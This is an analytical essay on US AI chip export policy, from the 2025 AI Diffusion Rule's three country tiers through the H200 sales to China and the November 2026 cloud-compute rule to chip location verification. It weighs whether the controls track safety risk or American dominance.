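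Some contact has continued. In April 2026, two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, joined a panel on existential risk hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders, according to AI Frontiers. Interest in the subject inside China does not depend on American approval. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses the views of three scientists, two of whom lead state-backed AI laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. But prominent scientists who speak at public events may be unusually willing to work with Americans, or unusually free to do so. This evidence would not include younger researchers who turned down an invitation.

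The damage may also extend beyond China. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister endorsed human control over AI, but Pakistan also warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, so its position was not independent of Beijing's. Still, Pakistan accepted the aim of AI safety while suspecting those who invoke it, which is the reaction that worries Qian.

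A better test of the claim about researchers would compare how often Chinese and American scientists wrote AI safety papers together before and after October 2022, using other areas of AI as a baseline. If the controls damaged trust over safety in particular, joint papers on safety should have fallen further than joint papers in other areas. Interviews with Chinese researchers who had declined to collaborate could then establish whether the chip controls were the reason.

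## Did the AI Diffusion Rule sort countries by risk or by allegiance?

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers of access to American AI chips. The tiers are a more direct test of the charge of hegemony than speeches or summits. Officials should have favoured countries that guard chips well if they mainly wanted to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, and countries that follow Washington if they mainly wanted to build an American bloc.

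Companies never had to comply with the rule. Shortly before the 15 May 2025 deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and said it would formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The tiers are therefore evidence of what officials intended and how other countries reacted, but not of what the caps would have done.

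### Three tiers and the ways around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed it for some destinations.

| Tier | Members | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | United States and 18 partners | No licence, once the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules | No licence, if stored securely |
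| Middle | About 150 other countries | Licences normally approved up to a national cap, then refused | Licences normally refused to companies based there |
| Third | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The 18 partners were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. BIS said that all 18 governments had taken measures to prevent diversion, and that all 18 countries had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The first condition is about risk and the second is about allegiance. When BIS restated both conditions to explain the controls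 on models, it changed the second, requiring only that the ecosystem encourage uses with "significant economic benefits". BIS did not explain how any particular country had met or failed either condition.

Chips could also reach the middle tier outside the national cap:

- Any company could receive a small amount each year without a licence, if it certified that it had stayed within the limit.
- A national verified user (BIS's term was "validated end user") could buy far more for data centres in one country, under a separate limit that rose over time. It had to apply again for each further country, and BIS might first want assurances from the government there.
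- A universal verified user had to be based in the first tier. One authorisation let it build data centres throughout the first and middle tiers, and BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days.

The new controls on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no existing model had reached, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). They also covered foreign models trained on controlled American chips. People everywhere could still use the models through apps and programming interfaces, and open-weight models were exempt.

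Under that exemption, a US developer could have published its most advanced model for anyone to download. But it would have needed a licence to send the same weights to a bank based in Poland, and BIS expected to refuse it. BIS argued that open models helped small firms and independent safety researchers, and that for now these benefits outweighed the risks.

### What BIS said the rule was for

BIS did not use the word "safety" when it explained the October 2022 controls, but it gave safety reasons for the Diffusion Rule that went well beyond concerns about China's military. It wrote that AI could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might keep the model's abilities permanently. BIS also quoted a presidential memorandum's warning that AI systems without protections could cause harm "even without malicious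 intent", which would include accidental harm.

One argument, similar to those of safety researchers, is that spreading the largest clusters and most advanced models in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop "safety mitigations" before that generation reached the whole world.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited national advantage alongside safety in the same document, writing that US security requires the country to "maintain technological leadership in the global AI industry". The document did not limit what American developers could train at home, and none of the 19 conditions for verified users required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

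### What the cap came to in chips

BIS expressed its limits in total processing performance (TPP), on which an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,832. The national cap was therefore:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The other limits convert in the same way.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| National cap, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
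| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National verified user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National verified user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives almost identical figures, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also puts the national cap at about 50,000 high-end chips.

The cap was a lot of computing power in early 2025. CSIS notes that GPT-4 had been trained on about 25,000 older and weaker chips. But the cap would have stayed the same until the end of 2027 while the largest data centres grew. The Colossus 2 site in Tennessee now has about 24 times as much computing power as the whole cap.

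The limit on small orders was generous compared with the national cap. Thirty companies that each bought the maximum could have imported more chips in one year than the cap allowed in three, and their purchases would not have counted towards it. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that a buyer could exploit this by setting up shell companies, and proposed a limit of about 300 chips. BIS's choice makes more sense if it was mainly worried about a few enormous clusters, as it said it was, than if it wanted to close every route by which chips might reach China.

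### Who was in the first tier?

Alliance with the United States predicts fairly well which countries were in the first tier. Twelve of the 18 partners belong to NATO. Of the others, Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, and New Zealand shares intelligence with it. The exceptions are Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, which Washington does not formally recognise.

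But BIS put 19 other NATO members in the middle tier. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 partners as allies that had explicitly aligned with Washington's China policies, especially on export controls. Lithuania fits that explanation poorly. It let Taiwan open an office in its capital in 2021, and China restricted trade with it in response, yet BIS still put it in the middle tier. CSIS finds it striking that BIS left Poland and all three Baltic states out of the top tier despite their vigorous support for US security policy.

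Features relevant to safety do not predict the first tier any better. BIS's existing groups of trusted countries for ordinary exports of sensitive goods gave India, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland easier access than Taiwan, but the Diffusion Rule gave Taiwan easier access than those four. Safety institutions do not seem to have counted for much either. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Seven of the nine, counting the United States, were in the first tier, but Kenya and Singapore were put in the middle tier, and 12 of the 18 US partners in the first tier had not joined the network in their own right. BIS did set standards for data centre security, but it applied them to companies seeking verified status and did not use them to rank countries.

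Importance to the AI industry may explain the list better than loyalty or safety. The United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to help control chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips. Ireland hosts the European operations of many American technology companies. According to CSIS, nine of the 18 partners planned more than a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity, compared with four countries in the middle tier. BIS may have been most reluctant to offend governments whose cooperation it needed. This is an inference from the list, but it would explain why neutral Ireland was treated better than Lithuania.

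### Six difficult cases

The middle tier included several countries that one account or the other would have put in the first.

| Country | Relationship with the United States | Reported risk of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Close security partner | High, in the view of US officials in 2026 |
| India | Growing partner with a tradition of non-alignment | Possible next route for smugglers, according to Carnegie Endowment |
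| Israel | Close security partner | Low, according to Carnegie Endowment |
| Switzerland | Neutral | Low, according to Carnegie Endowment |
| Poland | NATO ally | Low, according to Carnegie Endowment; CSIS thinks officials saw a risk in Eastern Europe |
| Portugal | NATO ally | Low, according to Carnegie Endowment |

Singapore fits the risk account best. It is friendly to Washington and has an AI safety institute, but it is also a trading hub through which chips can easily pass. Switzerland fits the allegiance account, since neutrality is the obvious difference between it and its neighbours, although the rule did not penalise Ireland for its neutrality. India's placement fits both.

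Neither risk nor allegiance easily explains why Israel, Poland and Portugal were left off the list of favoured countries. CSIS suggests that BIS also unofficially favoured allies that enforced export controls as strictly as the US. That is plausible for some countries, but Portugal applies the same EU regulation on dual-use exports as Spain, which made the list. Any difference would have to be in how well their officials enforce it, and BIS published no comparison of enforcement. BIS may instead have drawn the list too narrowly. Carnegie Endowment's article on the repeal treats these omissions as mistakes and argues that the list should have included Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole of the European Union.

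### Keeping compute at home

BIS also limited where universal verified users could put their chips. A company based in the United States had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there. No universal verified user could place more than 25% outside the first tier, or more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

Suppose an American cloud company with this status owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It would have to keep 500,000 in the United States and could put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. That one company could have more chips in Malaysia than BIS would license for all unverified buyers there combined through 2027.

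The 25% limit could plausibly reduce risk. BIS believed that even a trusted company faced some danger of theft or diversion abroad, and the danger is greater where enforcement is weaker. The 7% limit is harder to justify. It might have stopped one foreign government from gaining leverage over a company by threatening to seize its data centres, but BIS did not give that reason, and the Carnegie Endowment thought the limit would add little security beyond the other requirements. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) pointed out that three countries at 7% each would use up 21 of the 25 percentage points, so companies would concentrate on a few large markets and leave most of the middle tier with very little.

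The risk of diversion cannot explain why American companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, even if the rest was all in Britain. A British company could install any number of chips in Britain without a licence. BIS can hardly have thought that chips in British data centres were at greater risk of diversion when an American company owned them.

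The requirement mostly protected the American lead. A defender could answer that a safety regulator would want the largest clusters in the United States, where the government can most easily inspect and regulate AI developers. This is reasonable, but no federal law at the time provided for much inspection or regulation of them. Carnegie Endowment's January commentary offers the simpler explanation that officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the most capable systems.

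It would have preserved that lead more than extended it. CSIS cites estimates from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that the United States already had over 50% of the world's AI data-centre capacity and the first tier over 75%. But individual companies could still have lost out. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, for example, would probably have put it over the 7% limit.

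### How other countries reacted

India and Israel complained about being left out of the first tier. In India, The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* cited earlier American embargoes on nuclear and space technology and suggested that Washington still saw India as defiant. It exaggerated some of the rule's effects, warning that Indian start-ups would lose access to Meta's Llama models, which were exempt because they were open.

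India's worry about hardware was better founded. CSIS put the country's planned AI data-centre capacity at about 3 gigawatts. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, the chips allowed under the national cap would have used a little over 60 megawatts, about a fiftieth of the planned capacity. India's close ties to American cloud companies would have reduced the cap's effect but made India more dependent on those companies.

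In *A new technology Cold War*, an opinion article for ITWeb Africa, Adams feared that the rule would widen the technology gap and turn African countries into "spectators". Adams wanted them to negotiate together through the African Union and invest in their own capacity. Few African countries would have come near the cap, because hardly any had data centres full of AI chips, so for most of the continent the objection was more about status than about access to chips. Eight African states, including Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo, were in the third tier. BIS had taken that tier from its existing list of arms embargoes, which also includes Haiti and is a crude guide to AI risk.

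The rule placed ten EU members in the first tier and 17 in the middle tier. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, noted that a cloud company with customers in Austria might have put its data centres in Germany to avoid needing a permit, which would have distorted the EU's single market. They reported bad feeling in many European capitals, even though the caps were high enough to make little difference in the short run.

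Hmaidi and Chang's explanation bears on the claim that safety language legitimates American dominance. European governments shared the aim of limiting China's military build-up, they wrote, but "few buy into Washington's claim to AI hegemony". They expected that countries would still have to follow the rules until someone else could supply high-end chips. If that is right, Europe would have complied out of dependence rather than persuasion. That would be domination in the everyday sense, with little of the consent that Robert Cox's definition of hegemony requires.

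Chinese officials objected partly on behalf of third countries, which made sense because BIS had left the restrictions on China unchanged. China stood to lose both access to chips in third countries and customers, since verified users had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers.

### American critics

Many American critics agreed that the United States should lead in AI but thought the rule would make it lose that lead. Brookings called the rule "a centrally planned global computing economy". It argued that BIS would create an artificial shortage of chips in about 150 countries and then let a few privileged American companies ration them. Those companies would grow close to their regulators and keep newcomers out. Countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would respond by building supply chains beyond the reach of US law, perhaps with Chinese help.

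Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected that the middle tier included many friends of the United States, and warned that China could spread its AI technology in these countries as it had its 5G equipment. Some of this opposition was self-interested, since the rule would have reduced these companies' sales or disrupted their plans.

The prediction that Chinese chipmakers would fill the gap was premature. US officials replied that China could not export many advanced chips while it was short of them itself, and Huawei still cannot meet Chinese demand. It is harder to dismiss CSIS's longer-term warning that middle-tier countries might develop their own cheaper, less advanced technologies and rely more on open-source models, many of them Chinese. Nobody can check that prediction because the rule never took effect.

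### The case for the rule

Defenders argue that a worldwide rule was the only practical response to smuggling. The United States restricted sales to much of the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop chips reaching China, and smuggling then appeared in Malaysia and Thailand. The Carnegie Endowment compares adding countries one at a time to whack-a-mole. A cap in every middle-tier country would have left smugglers with fewer places to go and given governments a reason to keep their limited supply from leaking to China.

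A uniform system was also likely to be faster. Under the 2023 rules, the Emirati company G42 obtained Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to give up its investments in Chinese firms and remove its Huawei equipment. Officials wanted standard conditions that other companies could meet without a special deal.

Some of those conditions were about security. Verified users could not have windows in the core server areas of their data centres, and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They had to vet staff, report where their chips were and plan for attempts to seize the chips.

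The rule had support from both parties. Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in the Wall Street Journal, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. It also acknowledged that the rule's complexity had worried partner countries.

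Defenders add that the caps would have affected only the few countries able to build very large data centres. CSIS replies that telling countries they were never likely to build frontier AI is very different from forbidding them to try. This is a good argument that the caps were not harmless, but it does not show that they were unnecessary. If frontier models are dangerous, a rule that stops a few large projects and leaves most users alone is well designed.

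### Which clauses separate the two accounts?

The best evidence that BIS sorted by risk is its treatment of countries that were not allies. Since 2023, buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a licence for any advanced chip. The rule would have let them place small orders without one and apply for verified status. A rule that only rewarded loyalty would not have made purchases easier for states with close ties to China. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was due to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027. On this reading, BIS set a cautious limit wherever smugglers or Chinese tenants might go, and let companies buy more if they proved they were secure.

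The best evidence that the rule sorted countries by allegiance is that meeting its security conditions did not free a company from limits. A Swiss company that met them all would still have faced a limit in Switzerland, which BIS set about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. A Spanish company could have bought unlimited chips for use in Spain without meeting the same conditions on guards and buildings. Nationality therefore counted for more than security, at least for the largest clusters.

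A defender of the rule can reply that allegiance is part of the risk. Guards cannot protect a data centre from the government of the country it stands in, and a government that is not an ally might seize the chips or lend them to China. This justifies some caution about non-allies, but it is a weak reason to restrict Swiss companies, and it does not justify restricting Portuguese ones, since Portugal is a US ally.

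The condition on Chinese suppliers served both security and allegiance. Chinese networking equipment inside a data centre could help spies, so removing it improves security. But verified users also had to end their dependence on advanced Chinese AI chips, and their parent companies and subsidiaries had to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology, even if none of them was American. These requirements went well beyond securing the data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* praises the scheme for giving middle-tier firms a reason to leave the Chinese ecosystem and join the American one, which is close to what critics mean by forcing countries to choose sides.

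BIS seems to have limited most countries because of risk, and exempted some based on a mixture of alliance and industrial importance. It did not say how a country could move from the middle tier to the first. If diversion had been the only concern, BIS could have published the enforcement standard a government had to meet. The Carnegie Endowment wanted Washington to make clear that countries could move up, partly so that the rule would not seem designed to exclude the Global South permanently. But it advised against specifying the exact reforms, because vagueness would preserve American bargaining power.

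## What do US chip rules since the tiers were dropped reveal about their purpose?

The Biden administration defended the three tiers by citing both safety and American leadership, which made it hard to tell how much the safety argument mattered. The Trump administration abandoned the tiers in May 2025 and spoke openly of dominance while it loosened some controls, kept others and tightened a few. The controls on China mostly survived, and the limits on friendly countries disappeared until November 2026, when five countries faced new ones. If chip controls had depended mainly on the safety argument, they should have weakened everywhere once officials stopped making it.

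### Dominance as official policy

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, opens with a statement by President Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. The plan makes selling chips and withholding them parts of one policy. It says the United States should export its whole AI "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", because those countries would otherwise buy from its rivals. It also says the United States should deny advanced compute to adversaries, for reasons of competition and security. If allies supply what the United States withholds, the plan suggests using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against them.

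An executive order signed the same month set up a programme to promote these exports. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. The Commerce Department chooses which packages the government will support with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

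The plan and the programme fit the dominance rationale. They also come close to hegemony in Robert Cox's sense, since they offer benefits to countries that join and keep open the option of penalising those that undercut the controls. But countries are meant to join because American AI is good and the financing is attractive, not because of safety.

Under the plan, the government would test frontier models for risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and support research on understanding and controlling AI systems. None of these safety measures depends on which countries have chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had linked safety to chip exports on the grounds that a slower spread of large clusters would give people time to make each generation of AI safer. Without that argument, officials who wanted market share had little reason to cap chip sales to friendly countries such as Portugal or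 India.

The safety argument therefore probably mattered most for the limits on non-rival countries, while rivalry was enough to sustain the controls on China. The decision to drop the tiers does not prove this, because chipmakers and partner governments had also lobbied against them, and a government that cared more about safety might have dropped them too.

### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government had already asked for 15% when it approved two weaker chips that August. The H200 was a much bigger concession because its total processing performance (TPP) is about 6.7 times that of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China.

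The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put the decision into a rule in January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, falls inside both limits. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. For chips within the limits, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided the applicant meets certain conditions. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists three of them:

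- **A volume cap of 50%.** Chinese buyers may receive at most half as much of a product's computing power as American buyers do.
- **Independent testing.** A laboratory in the United States confirms the chips' performance. This also brings the chips through American customs, where the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff.
- **Customer checks.** The seller has to know who will use the chips.

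BIS said the change was needed to maintain American "technological superiority". The H200 rule largely restores the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan gave up in 2022.

The sale is hard to defend on safety grounds. The H200 was no less useful for designing weapons than when BIS first restricted it. BIS did not argue that only the newest models are really dangerous and that China can therefore safely have chips from a few years ago, though a defender of the sale could. The volume cap rises as Americans buy more H200s, whatever Chinese buyers do with theirs, so it keeps China behind the United States without keeping it below any particular level of danger. The customer checks could make military use harder. The payment does little for safety, though a higher price may lead Chinese companies to buy fewer chips.

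The sale also shows that the dominance rationale can support opposite policies. Officials who want the largest possible lead would refuse to sell the H200, while those who want the world to run on American technology would sell it, because Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also use its software and are slower to move to Huawei. The decision is therefore hard to explain if Washington simply wants to hold China down, as some critics say. It fits better with the criticism that Washington wants to set the terms on which China may buy.

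### Cutting foreigners off from two models

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for about three weeks. The order did not concern chips, but it helps in judging chip policy because officials accepted obvious harm to American business for a safety reason. The same government was urging other countries to build on American AI, and Indian banks, among others, learned from the order that they could lose access to such AI overnight. Officials interested only in dominance would probably not have done this on purpose.

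The June order did not follow alliances either, because a British user lost access along with a Chinese one. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had let people everywhere use the most advanced American models through apps and programming interfaces. The June order restricted this kind of access. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had historically held that no export takes place when a foreigner uses software on an American server without downloading it.

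Of the four cases, only this one is explained better by safety than by dominance, though safety doesn't explain why officials restricted access by nationality. The reason for the reversal is less clear. If officials restored access because Anthropic had fixed a weakness in its safeguards, they were treating the order as a safety measure that should end with the danger. But Howard Lutnick spoke of "alignment" with US interests, which could mean better safeguards or something more political.

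### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. Wiley traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS held that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. Introl reports that the House had already voted 369–22 for a bill to close the gap.

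The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security closes much of it by controlling the chips that go into the data centre:

1. A company wants to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world. It knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China.
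2. The company needs a licence, even if the Chinese customer gets its computing power through an intermediary. BIS decides case by case.
3. If the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need a licence at that point.
4. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Those that continue without one after 17 February 2027 face future export restrictions.

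Morrison Foerster adds that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between connected sites. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts because it did not think they posed the same threat.

The threshold is low. At the power use of a typical H100 cluster, 760 chips draw about one megawatt, whereas ByteDance planned to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia alone. Training the Chinese model LongCat 2.0 took about 10²⁵ operations. If 760 H100s ran at 40% of their rated speed, a common rule of thumb, the time needed would be:

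10²⁵ ÷ (760 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds

That is more than a year for the final training run alone. A company below the threshold can still run finished models and do smaller experiments, but it will struggle to train a competitive model at one site. A much higher threshold would have let developers rent large clusters at several unconnected data centres.

The security argument for this part of the rule is sound. A model trained on rented chips is as dangerous as one trained on chips the developer owns, so BIS could reasonably call the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. The reasons BIS gave mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but they also include "algorithmic theft", which mainly threatens American companies' lead.

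Another part of the rule is harder to reconcile with safety. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the special export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The controls on weights were among the Diffusion Rule's clearest safety measures, and BIS dropped them after Anthropic had built models that could find and combine software vulnerabilities by themselves. BIS had never enforced these controls, and the government can restrict models in other ways, as it did in the June order. Still, officials mainly concerned about misuse would probably have kept or replaced the controls.

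The rule does borrow a term from the safety debate. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". Safety researchers use the term for a system that greatly surpasses people, often when warning that people might lose control of it, but the rule's "super intelligence semiconductors" are chips that Nvidia already sells. The new name makes the controls sound more urgent but adds no safeguard against loss of control.

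### Who wrote the rule, and why then?

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually credit their own rules to others, so the wording may be a sign of disagreement inside the government. Neither body tests AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does. The authorship therefore suggests that officials saw rented compute more as a strategic issue than an AI safety issue, but this is weak evidence because the National Security Council also deals with weapons and cyberattacks.

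John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave both rationales in one sentence of his statement on the rule. He said it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The rule's timing may be partly due to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier, after reports about his personal conduct and his ties to a business associate under scrutiny in Washington. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. As in October 2022, BIS acted before inviting public comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure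 for emergencies. Companies had been renting compute to Chinese customers for years, so the urgency was at least partly political.

The haste also left operators in an awkward position. In its 31 May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activity if they otherwise followed the rules. Morrison Foerster thinks the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

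### Five countries and their responses

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States, and subsidiaries of American parents, do not need the licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

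A comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule shows who gained and who lost.

| Buyer of chips for a data centre in Malaysia | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Small orders without a licence; with universal verified status, up to 7% of its AI compute | No licence, with reporting |
| Japanese company | Same as an American company | Licence |
| Malaysian company | Small orders without a licence; more under the national cap or with verified status | Licence |

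The new rule sets no national cap, so a Malaysian company could in principle buy more chips than before if BIS approved each licence. But it can no longer count on being able to buy up to 1,700 H100s a year through small orders. The American company is no longer bound by the 7% limit, and the Japanese company has lost its equal standing with the American one.

Malaysia seems to have the most at stake. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that on 12 November, days before the rule came out, Malaysia announced it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips. The article quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expected the US measures to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres. He thought Malaysia could suffer most and that the effects might spread to Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Why is the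 US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data centre industry as booming, and Chinese tenants account for part of that boom. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

These cautious responses are poor evidence of consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and listed import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system as possible consequences. It also threatened to blacklist foreign companies and individuals involved. A government that disliked the rule, whether Brazil's or Malaysia's, would have good reason to say little. Malaysia's proposed law may reflect real concern about smuggling, but it may also be an attempt to get off the list.

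### Diversion risk and the American exemption

The evidence of diversion through Southeast Asia is fairly strong. Smuggling appeared in Malaysia and Thailand after the United States restricted sales to other regions in 2023. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed made $12 billion in AI chip deals, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. But none of this evidence concerns Brazil, so it does not explain why BIS put Brazil on the list.

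The exemption for American companies is partly defensible. US prosecutors can reach a company's managers and records more easily when its headquarters are in the United States, and BIS learns from the reports where the chips went. The exemption also doesn't let American cloud companies rent freely to Chinese customers, because the 12 million TPP limit applies to them too.

But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of the risk that its chips will go missing. The exemption covers an American start-up with no record of guarding hardware but not a large Japanese bank with strict security. BIS could have offered the same terms to any company that agreed to reporting and inspections, as it had planned for verified users under the AI Diffusion Rule. Tracking the chips, as the Chip Security Act would require, would be a more direct check than asking where the buyer is headquartered.

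The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. They can install AI chips for a hospital in Jakarta without waiting for the licence that an Indonesian competitor would need. Over time this should move business in the five countries towards American operators, which is the aim of the export programme. The risk of diversion can explain why BIS wanted to know where chips in Southeast Asia were going, but not why only American companies may report this instead of applying for a licence.

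## Does building controls into the chip strengthen the charge?

An export licence controls a chip only until it reaches the buyer, whose existing chips keep working even if the supplier later changes its mind. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on or limit how or where the chip runs, could remove the buyer's protection against such a change. Critics see them as a deeper form of control than export licences because the supplier's government could keep some power over machines that other people own.

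Firmware is the software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. Modern AI chips generally accept new firmware only if it carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. This keeps criminals from installing their own code, but it also means that the manufacturer, and not the owner, can change what the chip does after the sale. An owner can refuse an update but then misses its security fixes. Nvidia holds the keys to its own chips and must obey US law, so some of the power that critics fear already exists, and a legal mandate would make its use routine.

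### From reporting to restriction

The main types of mechanism give different powers to different people.

| Mechanism | Power it gives | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | To learn roughly where a chip is, then investigate or refuse the buyer more chips | Whoever runs the checks, and any agency that sees the results |
| Usage reporting | To learn how much computing a customer does, and perhaps what kind | Whoever receives the reports |
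| Licence that expires | To stop or slow a chip by not renewing its licence | Whoever issues the licences, and any government that can instruct the issuer |
| Remote disabling | To stop a chip at a chosen moment | Whoever can send the command, including a thief who steals the key |

Location verification reveals the least, since an exporter usually has to tell the US government where a controlled chip is going anyway. Usage reports could expose a company's research plans or a foreign ministry's projects.

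Expiring licences may give a government more leverage than remote disabling does. Disabling a chip remotely requires someone to send a command, which is an openly hostile act, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops working if the issuer doesn't renew it. The chips could also stop during a war or a long network failure, even if nobody wanted them to.

The technology for reporting a chip's location is close to the technology for restricting its use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods that can show where a chip has been and restrict where it operates. A buyer who accepts location checks therefore has reason to ask whether a future firmware update might add restrictions.

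### How signal timing locates a chip

A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in southern Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

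200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. But if the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Shenzhen and all of Malaysia. The chip may be in China, or the network may be slow. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so the method works best with servers close to the chips.

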